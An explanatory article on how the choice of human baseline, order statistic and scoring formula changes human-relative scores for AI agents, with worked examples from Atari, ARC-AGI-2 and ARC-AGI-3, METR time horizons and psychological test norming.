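# How the choice of human baseline and scoring formula shapes conclusions about AI agents

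## How a score relative to humans is built

A human-relative score compares an AI system's performance with a person's on the same task. Researchers who test AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps by acting in an environment) report these scores in several forms. Some give an agent's efficiency in a puzzle game as a percentage of a human's. Others rescale video-game points so that a human player scores 100%, or give the length of the tasks an agent can handle in hours of human work. Much of the method comes from research on Atari video games in the 2010s, and it has since spread to tests of general-purpose language models.

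All of these numbers come out of the same four steps:

1. Measure raw performance, for example in points, actions or completed tasks.
2. Pick a reference human: the person, or the statistic computed from several people, whose performance counts as 100%.
3. Transform the comparison. The evaluator may divide one number by the other, subtract a floor first, square the result or limit it.
4. Combine the results over many tasks into one figure, usually with some kind of average.

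The agent's behaviour affects the score only through the measurement. The evaluator chooses the rest, including the human baseline and the scoring formula, so two evaluators with identical recordings of the same agent can publish quite different percentages.

### Why evaluators do not just report raw scores

Raw scores from different games have no common unit. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) illustrates this with two games, giving score ranges of −21 to 21 for Pong and 0 to 999,900 for Chopper Command. If the two scores are averaged, an agent that goes from losing every point in Pong to winning every point raises the average by 21. An improvement in Chopper Command of just 0.01% of the range raises it by about 50, so the average depends almost entirely on the Chopper Command score.

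An early remedy came from Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, the paper that introduced a widely used software platform for testing programs on Atari games. They rescaled each game to a range with a bottom and a top:

$$z = \frac{s - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Here $s$ is the agent's score and $z$ is the normalised score. The hard part is deciding how to set the two ends of the range, and none of the three methods described here needs human scores. The first divides by the score of an agent that presses buttons at random. This works poorly in Freeway, where the random agent scores close to zero, so learning agents with 10 to 20 points get normalised scores in the thousands. The second takes the range from a set of very simple agents, such as one that repeats a single action. The third takes the range from the competing algorithms themselves,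 which keeps every score between 0 and 1 but gives the best algorithm a 1 however badly it plays. In the game Venture, a learning method named BASS got a 1.0 although no agent in the study came close to human performance.

Scores from different games can be put on a common scale without a human baseline. Researchers add one because readers also want to know how the agent compares with people. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) explains that rescaling every game to its lowest and highest possible score makes the games comparable but does not show the gap between an algorithm and the average human.

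Bellemare and colleagues reported human scores only to give a sense of the level their agents had reached. The scores came from someone who had never played Atari games before and who played five episodes of selected games. They warned that people often play without trying to maximise the score, and that people bring knowledge to a game that a general learning program lacks. Both warnings still apply to scores that set human performance at 100%.

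### The human-normalised score

The usual Atari formula puts a random player at the bottom of the range and the reference human at the top:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

A random player therefore gets 0 and the reference human gets 1, or 100%. Pong makes a convenient example, with reference values from Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*: −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human. In the same study the learning agent DreamerV3 averaged −5.5 over 20 games. Its human-normalised score is

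$$\frac{-5.5 - (-20.7)}{14.6 - (-20.7)} = \frac{15.2}{35.3} \approx 43\%$$

Subtracting the random score makes a large difference here. DreamerV3 lost to its computer opponent on average, with a score of −5.5. Dividing that by the human score of 14.6 would give −38%, which would make the agent look worse than random play. Subtracting the random score from both shows that the agent had covered over two fifths of the distance from random play to the human.

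The gap between the random player's score and the human's also determines how many percentage points each game point is worth. In Pong the gap is 35.3 points, so one point is worth just under three percentage points. When the human barely beat the random player, small differences between agents become very large percentages. The reference table in *Atari-5* (2022), a paper on shrinking the standard set of 57 games to five, lists scores of −18.55 for random play and −16.4 for the human in Double Dunk, a basketball game. That gap is only 2.15 points, so one extra point raises an agent's relative score by about 47 percentage points.

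The scores for each game are then averaged. Simulus, another agent in the study by Lu and colleagues, averaged 20.8 in Pong, or 118%. That is about the maximum for Pong, since a perfect 21 would also round to 118%. In Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, Simulus averaged 161.5, or 555%. The mean of the two percentages is 336%, which is far from its score in either game.

Papers also describe the same human baseline differently. Lu and colleagues describe their reference values as the scores of professional human players, taken from a 2015 paper by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues. *Atari-5* lists the same values for Breakout (30.5) and Alien (7,127.7) under the heading "Av. Human". A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether 100% represents a professional or an average person.

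### ARC-AGI-3 and its efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new things. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The screen changes only in response to the player's moves, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The standard prompt gives AI models little information beyond the fact that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win.

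Each game has at least six levels, which the player must complete in order. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics that earlier ones introduced. The foundation has released 25 games to the public. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays these games, counts 183 levels across them. The foundation keeps another 110 games private, and these are harder. It uses 55 of them to test commercial models and 55 for its prize competition.

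Raw performance in ARC-AGI-3 is the number of actions an agent takes to complete each level. An action is a turn in which the agent does something to the game. Reasoning and calls to software tools do not count, so an agent can deliberate for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The foundation acknowledges in its paper that time, computing power and data are resources too, and calls measuring only actions an "opinionated decision".

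How a model compares with humans depends on whether the comparison counts actions or dollars. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model needed fewer actions than the reference human on 96% of levels. But the model cost far more than the human testers. Its highest-scoring run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the testers earned roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

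The test setup also affects the score. GPT-6 Astra's best score on those 55 games was 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. Its best score was 99.9% with a setup that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores used the same reference human and scoring formula.

To find the reference human, the foundation had about ten members of the public try each game, all of them seeing it for the first time. For each level it ranks the finishers, meaning the people who completed that level, by how many actions they took, and picks the upper median: the middle person, or the slower of the two middle people when the number is even. With four finishers, the reference is whoever came third. (Until April 2026 it was whoever came second, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains.)

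The comparison itself starts from the efficiency ratio, the reference human's number of actions divided by the agent's. A ratio of 1 means parity, and anything below 1 means that the agent used more actions. The benchmark's score, Relative Human Action Efficiency or RHAE (pronounced "ray"), uses the square of this ratio:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2$$

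ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives an example in which the human completes a level in 10 actions and the agent in 20. The efficiency ratio is 10/20, or 50%, and the level score is 0.5 squared, or 25%. A score of 25% here means that the agent used twice as many actions as the human, not four times as many. A level that the agent never completes scores zero, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human.

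Scoring each level separately solves the Pong and Chopper Command problem on a smaller scale. In one public game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so a count of actions over the whole game would mostly reflect level 6. The foundation averages the level scores within each game and weights each level by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, and level 6 counts six times as much. The benchmark score is the plain mean over all games.

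Take an imaginary agent in a game with six levels. It matches the reference human on levels 1 to 3, needs twice as many actions on levels 4 and 5, and never completes level 6. The level scores are 1, 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Multiplied by their weights they add up to 8.25, out of a possible 21, which makes a game score of 39%. Here is what the same playthrough would earn if the foundation had left out the squaring, the weights or both:

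| | All levels count equally | Later levels count more |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 67% | 50% |
| Efficiency ratio squared | 58% | 39% (RHAE) |

All four figures are calculated correctly for the same agent and the same reference human. The agent also completed five of the six levels, so an evaluator who ignored efficiency could report 83%.

### Rankings, gaps and trends

A time horizon uses human time as its unit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the agent takes. METR reads the time horizon off a curve fitted to the agent's successes and failures.

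People draw three kinds of conclusions from human-relative scores: rankings, gaps and trends. A ranking puts agents in order. In ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to 20 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%) ranks above Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%) on ARC-AGI-3. A gap is the distance between two agents, or between an agent and the reference human. A trend is how fast scores change as new models appear. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 had reached 100% by November.

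Changing the scoring formula can preserve the ranking of models but alter their measured gap to humans and the trend over time. Suppose three models, released a year apart, complete the same level in 40, 20 and 10 actions, and the reference human needed 10. Their efficiency ratios are 25%, 50% and 100%, and their RHAE level scores are 6.25%, 25% and 100%. The ranking is the same under both formulas, but the oldest model trails the human by 75 points on the efficiency ratio and by almost 94 on RHAE. The efficiency ratio doubles every year, while the RHAE score quadruples.

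## Best, second-best or median: picking one person from a sample

When several people take the same test, the evaluator has to reduce their results to one number before comparing an agent with it. A common method is to sort the results and take the one in a fixed position, such as the best, the second-best or the middle one. Statisticians call this value an order statistic. ARC-AGI-3 has used two order statistics since its launch, and switching between them can change a level score from 9% to 25% for the same play.

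### One level with eight players

Suppose eight people try a level of a puzzle game. Five finish it, in 20, 24, 40, 60 and 100 actions, and three give up. An agent then completes the level in 80 actions. Under ARC-AGI-3's squared formula, the agent's level score depends on the reference human like this:

| Reference human | Actions | Agent's level score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 20 | 6.25% |
| Second-best | 24 | 9% |
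| Median finisher | 40 | 25% |
| Lower median of all eight | 60 | 56% |
| Upper median of all eight | 100 | 156% before the cap |

In the last two rows, the three people who gave up rank behind everyone who finished. The two middle people of the eight, in fourth and fifth place, needed 60 and 100 actions. Textbooks usually average these two values, which would give a baseline of 80 actions and a score of exactly 100%. So the agent's 80 actions can count as a sixteenth of human performance, as equal to it, or as better than it.

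The size of the jump follows a simple rule. If the agent takes $a$ actions and the evaluator moves the baseline from $h$ to $h'$, the agent's own actions cancel out:

$$\frac{(h'/a)^2}{(h/a)^2} = \left(\frac{h'}{h}\right)^2$$

Changing the baseline from the second-best player (24 actions) to the median finisher (40) multiplies an agent's score by $(40/24)^2$, or about 2.8. Every agent whose score stays below the cap gets the same multiplier on that level, so the agents keep their order, but the gaps between them grow. A second agent that needed 40 actions would score 36% against the second-best player, 27 points ahead of the first agent. Against the median finisher, it would score 100% and lead by 75 points.

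The choice of rule can also change how agents rank across several levels, because each level has its own multiplier. On a level with only two finishers, the second-best player and the upper-median finisher are the same person, so the multiplier is 1. Suppose that under the second-best rule, agent A scores 9% on the level described above and 0% on a level with two finishers, while agent B scores 0% and 12%. Agent B is ahead under that rule, but the median-finisher rule raises agent A's 9% to 25% and leaves agent B's 12% unchanged, which puts agent A ahead.

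### Second place depends on how many people play

"Second-best" sounds like a definite standard, but coming second out of 54 is harder than coming second out of ten. Imagine everyone who might have taken the test standing in a line, from the fewest actions to the most. Ten people drawn at random cut the line into eleven stretches, which are equally long on average. To reach the second-best of the ten you have to walk past two of those stretches. With $n$ players, the second-best therefore stands, on average, this far down the line:

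$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

In a sample of ten players, the second-best, used as the reference human, sits at about the top 18% of the population (2/11). In a sample of 54, the second-best sits at about the top 4% (2/55). The best player's position shifts similarly, from the top 9% to the top 2%. The upper median hardly changes, going from the top 55% (sixth of ten players) to the top 51% (28th of 54).

The human results that ARC Prize published for its 25 public games list 54 plays of the game lp85 and between 10 and 15 plays of every other game. If all 54 counted towards the baseline, the old second-best rule set the baseline at a top-4% performance in lp85 and a top-18% performance in the games with ten players. That may overstate the difference, because ARC Prize may have excluded some of the lp85 plays. According to its paper, exactly ten people tested each game.

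Sampling noise also affects the baseline, because the top 18% is only an average. With ten players, the second-best comes from the top 5% of the population about 9% of the time, and from outside the top 40% about 5% of the time. In a benchmark with well over a hundred levels, a few baselines will therefore be close to expert play and a few will be ordinary. The median is noisy too, since the sixth of ten players comes from the top 30% about 5% of the time.

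### A reference human made of several people

ARC-AGI-3 picks its reference separately for each level, so the "human" whose performance counts as 100% over a whole game is usually a composite. Here are three imaginary players who each need 60 actions for a game with three levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Player B | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
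| Player C | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Best on each level | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Second-best on each level | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The composite of the best results needs half as many actions as any real player. *ARC-AGI-3* reports such a composite, called the "best first-run playthrough", for comparison but not for scoring.

No player in the table scores 100% against the second-best composite (which is also the median one, with three players) if the evaluator caps each level at 100%, even though the composite's total equals each player's total. Every player matches or beats the composite on two levels but needs 30 actions instead of 20 on the third, where the squared score is 44%. If the levels count equally, all three players get 81%, because the cap prevents their strong level from making up for their weak one. Raising the cap to 115%, the current limit, increases their scores only to 86%.

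### ARC-AGI-3 changes its baseline

ARC-AGI-3 originally used the second-best player on each level as its human baseline. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation left out the top player to remove outliers while keeping a realistic standard of competent play. On 14 April 2026, the foundation switched to the upper-median finisher. It also raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115% that day, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

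By then people had submitted almost a million scorecards for the public games, and ARC Prize says these exposed two problems. The first was luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. The second was the composite problem, in which someone could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%.

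Luck can affect the baseline. Suppose a level has two doors that look the same. Behind one, the exit is 10 actions away, and behind the other is a dead end that adds 20 more. If ten people guess, there is a 99% chance that at least two guess right, so the second-best player almost always sets a baseline of 10 actions. An equally clever agent that opens the wrong door needs 30 actions and scores 11%. Under the new rule, the baseline comes from the sixth-best of the ten players. It is 10 actions if six or more people guess right, which happens 38% of the time, and 30 actions otherwise. The new rule makes lucky players less likely to set the baseline, but on a level like this the baseline still depends on how many people happen to guess right.

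ARC Prize describes the combined effect of both updates as marginal, an increase of 0.5 percentage points for humans and AI. A small increase is unsurprising for AI models, because a new baseline multiplies scores and the models scored below 1% in April 2026. Even a multiplier of 2.8 would have added less than two points to their scores, though it would take an agent from 20% to 56%. The half-point increase therefore reflects the models' low scores at the time more than the effect of the rule. The increase for humans is surprisingly small, given that the median finisher's own level score rises from 36% to 100% in the example with eight players.

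### Why the order of the models changed

The foundation's technical report came out with one table of model scores in March and another in the version of 20 April. The March figures below are those that The Decoder took from the report at launch, and the April figures come from *ARC-AGI-3*:

| Model | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
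| Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first, and Gemini and GPT each dropped a place. The new baseline may explain this, since the order can change when levels have different multipliers. Opus's score doubled, which would require a baseline about 1.4 times as high on the levels that earned its points, and an increase of that size is quite possible.

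But the new baseline can't explain GPT 5.4's drop from 0.26% to 0.20%. At least two people finished every level, and the upper-median finisher is never faster than the second-best, so the new baseline is at least as lenient as the old one on every level. The higher cap can't lower a score either. If the foundation had only rescored the same playthroughs, no model could have lost points. Rounding can't explain the drop, because 0.26% rounds to 0.3%. Grok's result is also hard to explain by rescoring. Its March score was below 0.005%, and reaching even 0.05% would take a multiplier of more than ten, or a baseline over three times as high.

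Something else must have changed, perhaps the playthroughs or the games. The April table covers the 55 private games used for commercial models, and the changelog lists no updates to those, although ARC Prize released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on the day it changed the scoring.

Small differences in play could have changed the order anyway. An agent that matches the reference human on the first two levels of one six-level game, and completes nothing else in all 55 games, scores 0.26%, which is more than the difference between Opus's two results.

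Even the headline score at launch differs between sources. ARC Prize (2026) announced the benchmark with "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%", but the top score was 0.37% in the March table and 0.50% in the April table. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the launch score as 0.51%. These figures all support the claim that models scored below 1% at launch, but not any firm claim about which of the leading models was best.

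### Leaving out the people who did not finish

The April rule uses the median finisher as its reference. ARC Prize called this reference the "median tested human" when summarising how GPT-6 Astra had beaten it on most levels, but the median finisher and the median tester are different people if many testers never finished.

ARC Prize's published table of human results covers 342 plays of the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. More than half of the players finished in only six games (cd82, m0r0, r11l, sc25, tu93 and vc33). Exactly half finished in another four, and fewer than half in the remaining 15. In 19 of the 25 games, therefore, the upper-median player among all players did not complete the last level, so there is no number of actions to compare an agent with.

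Taking the median of the finishers avoids that gap, but the standard then gets tougher as fewer people finish. The next table shows where the reference human for the last level ranks among everyone who played. The last column converts that rank into an average place in the population, using the same reasoning as for second place.

| Game | Players | Finishers | Rank of the reference human | Average place in the population |
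|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 6th | top 55% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 5th | top 42% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 4th | top 31% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 8th | top 15% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 2nd | top 13% |

The reference is a typical player in r11l, but in bp35 it is the slower of the only two people who finished. Five of the public games had just two or three finishers. The April change made no difference on the last levels of those games, because the upper median of two or three people is the second-best.

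The standard also rises within a game because players drop out. Ten people played ka59, which has seven levels. Seven completed level 1, so the reference there is the fourth-best of ten. Five completed levels 2 to 5, where the reference is the third-best. Only three completed level 7, which carries the most weight, so the reference there is the second-best, as under the old rule.

GPT-6 Astra's result is stronger because the median it beat leaves out everyone who got stuck, which makes it harder to beat than the median tester. But readers who take 100% to be what an ordinary person scores will be misled.

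momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a series of forum posts, makes this criticism of the revised rules. The foundation takes its baseline from successful players and then calls that baseline 100%, without analysing how people score on average. momom2 calls the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result, and puts the average human score at somewhere between 40% and 80%. That is a rough estimate, read off the paper's graphs with the help of an AI model.

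The published table allows a partial check. A game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the player completed, so someone who completes three of six levels gets at most 6/21, or 29%. For the five games with exactly ten plays, ARC Prize lists how far every player got:

| Game | Highest possible average score of the ten players |
|---|---|
| r11l | 100% |
| ar25 | 74% |
| vc33 | 71% |
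| ft09 | 46% |
| ka59 | 44% |

The mean of these is 67%. That figure assumes every player matched the baseline on every level they completed, but some were slower, so the actual average must be lower. These five games also had a higher completion rate than the public set as a whole (56% against 42%). So momom2 is right that the average tester scores far below 100%, and the top of the 40% to 80% range looks too high. But momom2 goes too far in complaining that the metric comes close to measuring only whether an AI matches the best human. In r11l the baseline is the sixth-best player out of ten, and an agent that needs a third more actions than the baseline still gets 56% for the level.

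There is a reasonable case for leaving out the people who didn't finish, because an evaluator has no action count for them and giving up doesn't show that they couldn't have finished. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although testers could play for 20 minutes before anyone asked them to wrap up. Testers earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard game and trying an easier one. The foundation noticed a few people racing through games like this and excluded their sessions, but others may have done the same less obviously. The 42% completion rate therefore depends on these conditions, and more patient or better-paid testers would probably have finished more often.

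Other researchers filter their human data for different reasons. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while they played the same 25 games. Participants had to beat a practice game within ten minutes to enter the study, and the analysis uses only the 144 completed games, which came from 64 people. This suits a study of how people work out unfamiliar rules, but using those playthroughs as a baseline would mean comparing agents only with people who had both beaten the practice game and completed the game in question. METR also bases its estimates of task length on people who succeeded.

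The problem largely disappears when a game awards points, because even a player who makes no progress has a score. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an AI system that plays games from visual input, describes the human study behind the AI GameStore benchmark. In that study, 106 people each played ten randomly assigned games for two minutes per game, and the reference for each game was the median score of everyone who played it.

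### The 100% human panel of ARC-AGI-2

A similar dispute surrounds the foundation's previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few example grids before and after a transformation, and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The benchmark's leaderboard lists a "human panel" at 100%.

The panel's score means that at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each puzzle solved it, not that anyone solved all the puzzles. One critic found from the foundation's chart of the results that an average of about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 puzzles used for testing commercial models. The average person therefore solved 53% of them if nine people tried each puzzle, or 48% if ten did. The foundation's web page for the benchmark gives 60% as the average human performance, but does not make clear which puzzles that covers.

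A panel can look perfect even when its members are not. If ten people each have an even chance of solving any given puzzle, at least two of them will solve it 99% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, at least two will still solve it 85% of the time. The foundation left out puzzles that fewer than two people had solved, so the panel's score on the rest was bound to be 100%.

ARC-AGI-3 uses the same rule, admitting a game only if at least two people complete all its levels. With ten players, a game that only one person in ten can finish has a 26% chance of being admitted. Admission is good evidence that some people can solve a game without training, but much weaker evidence that most people can.

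Whether the choice of human baseline matters depends on how well the AI scores. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, concluded from o3's result that leading models had far less than human-level general intelligence. A score of 3% is far below the human level whether that level is the average participant's 53% or the panel's 100%. A version of Gemini later scored about 85%, which is about 15 points below the panel but more than 30 points above the average participant, so the choice of baseline determined whether it was below or above human level.

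### What each reference is good for

The best player's result shows what a person can achieve on a first attempt. If nobody in the sample needed fewer than 20 actions, an agent that needs 15 has beaten every tester. But a single invalid record can distort this baseline, for example if one of ten supposed beginners has played the game before. When ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, it had data from people who had played online, but some of them might have played before logging in. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* says that ARC Prize would not use those data for standardised scoring and would run a controlled study instead.

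The main argument for using the second-best player is that it takes two such players to distort the baseline. An evaluator who wants a demanding standard could get the same protection by naming a percentile, whose meaning doesn't depend on sample size. "The top 20% of players" means the same thing with ten players as with 54, although the estimate is much less certain with ten.

The median finisher is a natural choice for measuring efficiency alone, since their action count is typical of the people who solved the level. ARC Prize argues that this baseline reflects "typical proficient human performance". But it excludes people who didn't finish, so it is a poor stand-in for the typical person on levels that most people fail.

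For that question, the median of all players is the better reference, and where it doesn't exist, the completion rate has to be used instead. In bp35, two of 14 people finished. An agent that finishes has outdone the median player, however many actions it takes, but may still score badly against the slower of those two people. Publishing the completion rate next to the efficiency score would show readers both facts.

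## Choosing the population: beginners, experts or everyone

An evaluator has to decide whom to test before picking the best or the median player from the sample. ARC Prize invited members of the public who had never seen its games. If it had invited competitive puzzle players, or adults from every continent, the same agent would have received a different percentage. Leaving people out after testing has a similar effect. In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a handbook chapter on how testing programmes produce their scores, Moses (2025) warns that removing test-takers' data can narrow the population a scale describes, as happens when a baseline includes only people who finished.

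Psychologists have had to choose comparison populations for over a century, because nobody can interpret a raw score on an intelligence test without knowing how other people did.

### How psychologists norm a test

Norming a test means giving it to a group of people, the norm group, and using their results to interpret everyone else's. The group should take the test exactly as later test-takers will, as Angoff (1986) explains in *Test Scores and Norms*.

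The simplest way to use a norm group is the percentile rank: the share of the group who scored lower, with people on exactly the same score counting half. The course slides *Norms and Standardized Scores* give an example with 52 people, of whom 35 scored below 31 points and three scored exactly 31. The percentile rank of a score of 31 is therefore

$$\frac{35 + 0.5 \times 3}{52} \times 100 \approx 70$$

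A standard score measures the distance from the group's average instead, in units of the group's spread:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The 52 people averaged about 29.5 points with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a score of 31 has a $z$ of 0.46. Test publishers usually convert $z$ to a scale that is easier to read. On the modern IQ scale, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a $z$ of 0.46 becomes 107.

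The same gain in raw score can change a person's percentile rank by different amounts. In the same group, going from 25 points to 27 moves a person from the 3rd percentile to the 28th, because many people scored in that range. Going from 34 to 36 moves a person only from the 87th percentile to the 98th.

Tests that work like this are norm-referenced. A criterion-referenced test compares each person with a fixed standard, as the qualifying exams for doctors and airline pilots do. A trainee pilot who can't land the plane fails even if all the other trainees are worse. ARC-AGI-3 uses both kinds of measurement. Whether an agent completes a level doesn't depend on anyone else's performance, but its efficiency score depends on which people played.

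Researchers who score AI agents relative to humans borrow the idea of a norm group from psychology, but they usually keep only the reference human's result and discard the spread of scores within the group. Intelligence test makers once discarded the spread too, but eventually abandoned that approach.

### Why ratio IQ gave way to deviation IQ

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon released their intelligence test in 1905 to identify children who needed special help at school. Children worked through tasks graded by age and received an intellectual level in years. In a passage that Moses quotes, Binet and Simon call the scale "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences" rather than a measurement in the strict sense, though they thought it could serve as a measure in practice.

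In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing this mental age by the child's actual age. Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for the United States as the Stanford-Binet in 1916, multiplied the result by 100:

$$\text{ratio IQ} = \frac{\text{mental age}}{\text{chronological age}} \times 100$$

An eight-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old scores 125. The score is a ratio to a reference human, here the typical child of the same age, who scores 100.

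But the spread of these ratios changed with age. On the 1937 version of the Stanford-Binet, the standard deviation was about 12.5 points among six-year-olds and about 20 among twelve-year-olds. If the scores follow a bell curve, an IQ of 125 puts a six-year-old two standard deviations above average, in the top 2%, but a twelve-year-old only 1.25 standard deviations above average, in the top 11%. A six-year-old with an IQ of 125 who kept the same rank among children their age would have an IQ of 140 at twelve.

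The ratio made even less sense for adults. Performance on these tests eventually stops rising with age, so an adult's ratio IQ would fall with every birthday. David Wechsler's 1939 test for adults instead used deviation IQ, a standard score computed within the person's own age group. The Stanford-Binet adopted it in 1960. On Wechsler's scale, deviation IQ is $100 + 15z$, so 130 means two standard deviations above average at any age.

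An efficiency ratio has the same weakness as ratio IQ, with levels or games in place of ages. Suppose five people finish each of two levels, and an agent needs 60 actions on both:

| | Actions of the five finishers | Median | Agent's efficiency ratio | Finishers the agent beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | 36, 38, 40, 42, 44 | 40 | 67% | 0 of 5 |
| Level B | 15, 25, 40, 70, 120 | 40 | 67% | 2 of 5 |

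The agent gets the same ratio and squared score (44%) on both levels. But it played worse than every human who finished level A, and about as well as a slightly slow finisher on level B. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the evaluator publishes the spread of human results.

Percentiles can also hide large differences in efficiency. On level A, an agent that needs 46 actions and an agent that needs 4,600 both rank below everyone, although the first is nearly as efficient as a person and the second is extremely inefficient. The ratio separates them. Reporting both numbers shows how far the agent is from the reference human and how unusual that distance would be for a person.

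### Norms go out of date

A norm group also belongs to a particular time. The psychologist James Flynn looked at 46 years of American results and found that the population had gained an average of 0.33 IQ points a year, a rise now known as the Flynn effect. Maglione, Rodin and Kjer describe the consequence in *When Should I Update to the New Revision of a Test?*: newer norms are usually tougher than older ones. At Flynn's rate, someone who is exactly average today would score nearly 107 against norms from 20 years ago and appear to be at the 67th percentile. (Maglione and her co-authors work for Pearson, which sells new editions of tests, but professional bodies give similar advice about old norms.)

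The baselines for AI agents can age too. A world record in a video game can only go up, so an agent's fixed score can only fall relative to it. Once a benchmark of unfamiliar games is public, it becomes harder to find people who have never seen the games, and a second norm group may score higher simply because some of its members have already seen them.

The main American rulebook on these matters is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three professional associations publish it jointly, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*: one for educational research, one for psychology and one for educational measurement. The current edition dates from 2014, and a revision is under way. Its rules on norms ask a publisher for quite a lot:

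- The norms should refer to a clearly described population, and it should be one that users would ordinarily want to compare their own test-takers with.
- A report on the norms should specify who was in that population, how the publisher sampled them, what share took part, how it weighted the sample and when testing took place.
- The publisher should give descriptive statistics and say how precise the norms are.
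- When new research or changed conditions may make the scores less valid, the publisher should revise the test. The passage of time alone is not a reason.

AI evaluations rarely come close to this. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used the measurement literature to draw up a checklist for human baselines, then reviewed 115 baselines against it. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), including Wei, list the common faults: researchers test a few easy-to-reach people, give humans and models different test items, and don't report the uncertainty in the result.

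A small sample makes a baseline imprecise, which an evaluator can fix by testing more people of the same kind. That may not fix a convenience sample, such as the researchers' own students, because even a large one may represent the wrong population.

### Atari: a games tester or a world record

The most widely used human baseline in research on Atari games would fail the rule about a clearly described population. Some papers attribute it to professionals and others to average humans, while *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) calls it a beginner baseline. Each description is partly right. Mnih and colleagues took the scores from a professional games tester who was still close to a beginner at each game, having practised it for about two hours before playing episodes of up to five minutes.

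By 2019, learning agents were comfortably beating this tester. Rainbow, an agent that combined six improvements to an earlier learning method, had a median human-normalised score of about 200% and a mean of about 800%. Many researchers described results like these as superhuman. Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the tester's score with the world record, which they found for 58 games, and kept the rest of the formula. Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and the agent beat the record in only two games.

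The conversion between the two baselines is simple, because the agent's own lead over random play cancels out:

$$\frac{\text{score against the record}}{\text{score against the tester}} = \frac{\text{tester} - \text{random}}{\text{record} - \text{random}}$$

On the usual scale, where the tester's score counts as 100%, the median world record is 4,400%. In a game with a record at that level, an agent that matches the tester gets 100% on the usual scale and 2.3% on the new one, where the world record counts as 100%.

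As with the levels of ARC-AGI-3, each game has its own conversion factor. The factors vary enormously, and this changes which games an agent appears to be good at. Rainbow scored 20.9 in Pong and 417.5 in Breakout. Here are those results against the tester and against the highest score each game allows, which no record can exceed:

| | Rainbow's score | Against the tester | Against the highest possible score |
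|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 118% | 99.8% (maximum 21) |
| Breakout | 417.5 | 1,444% | 48% (maximum 864) |

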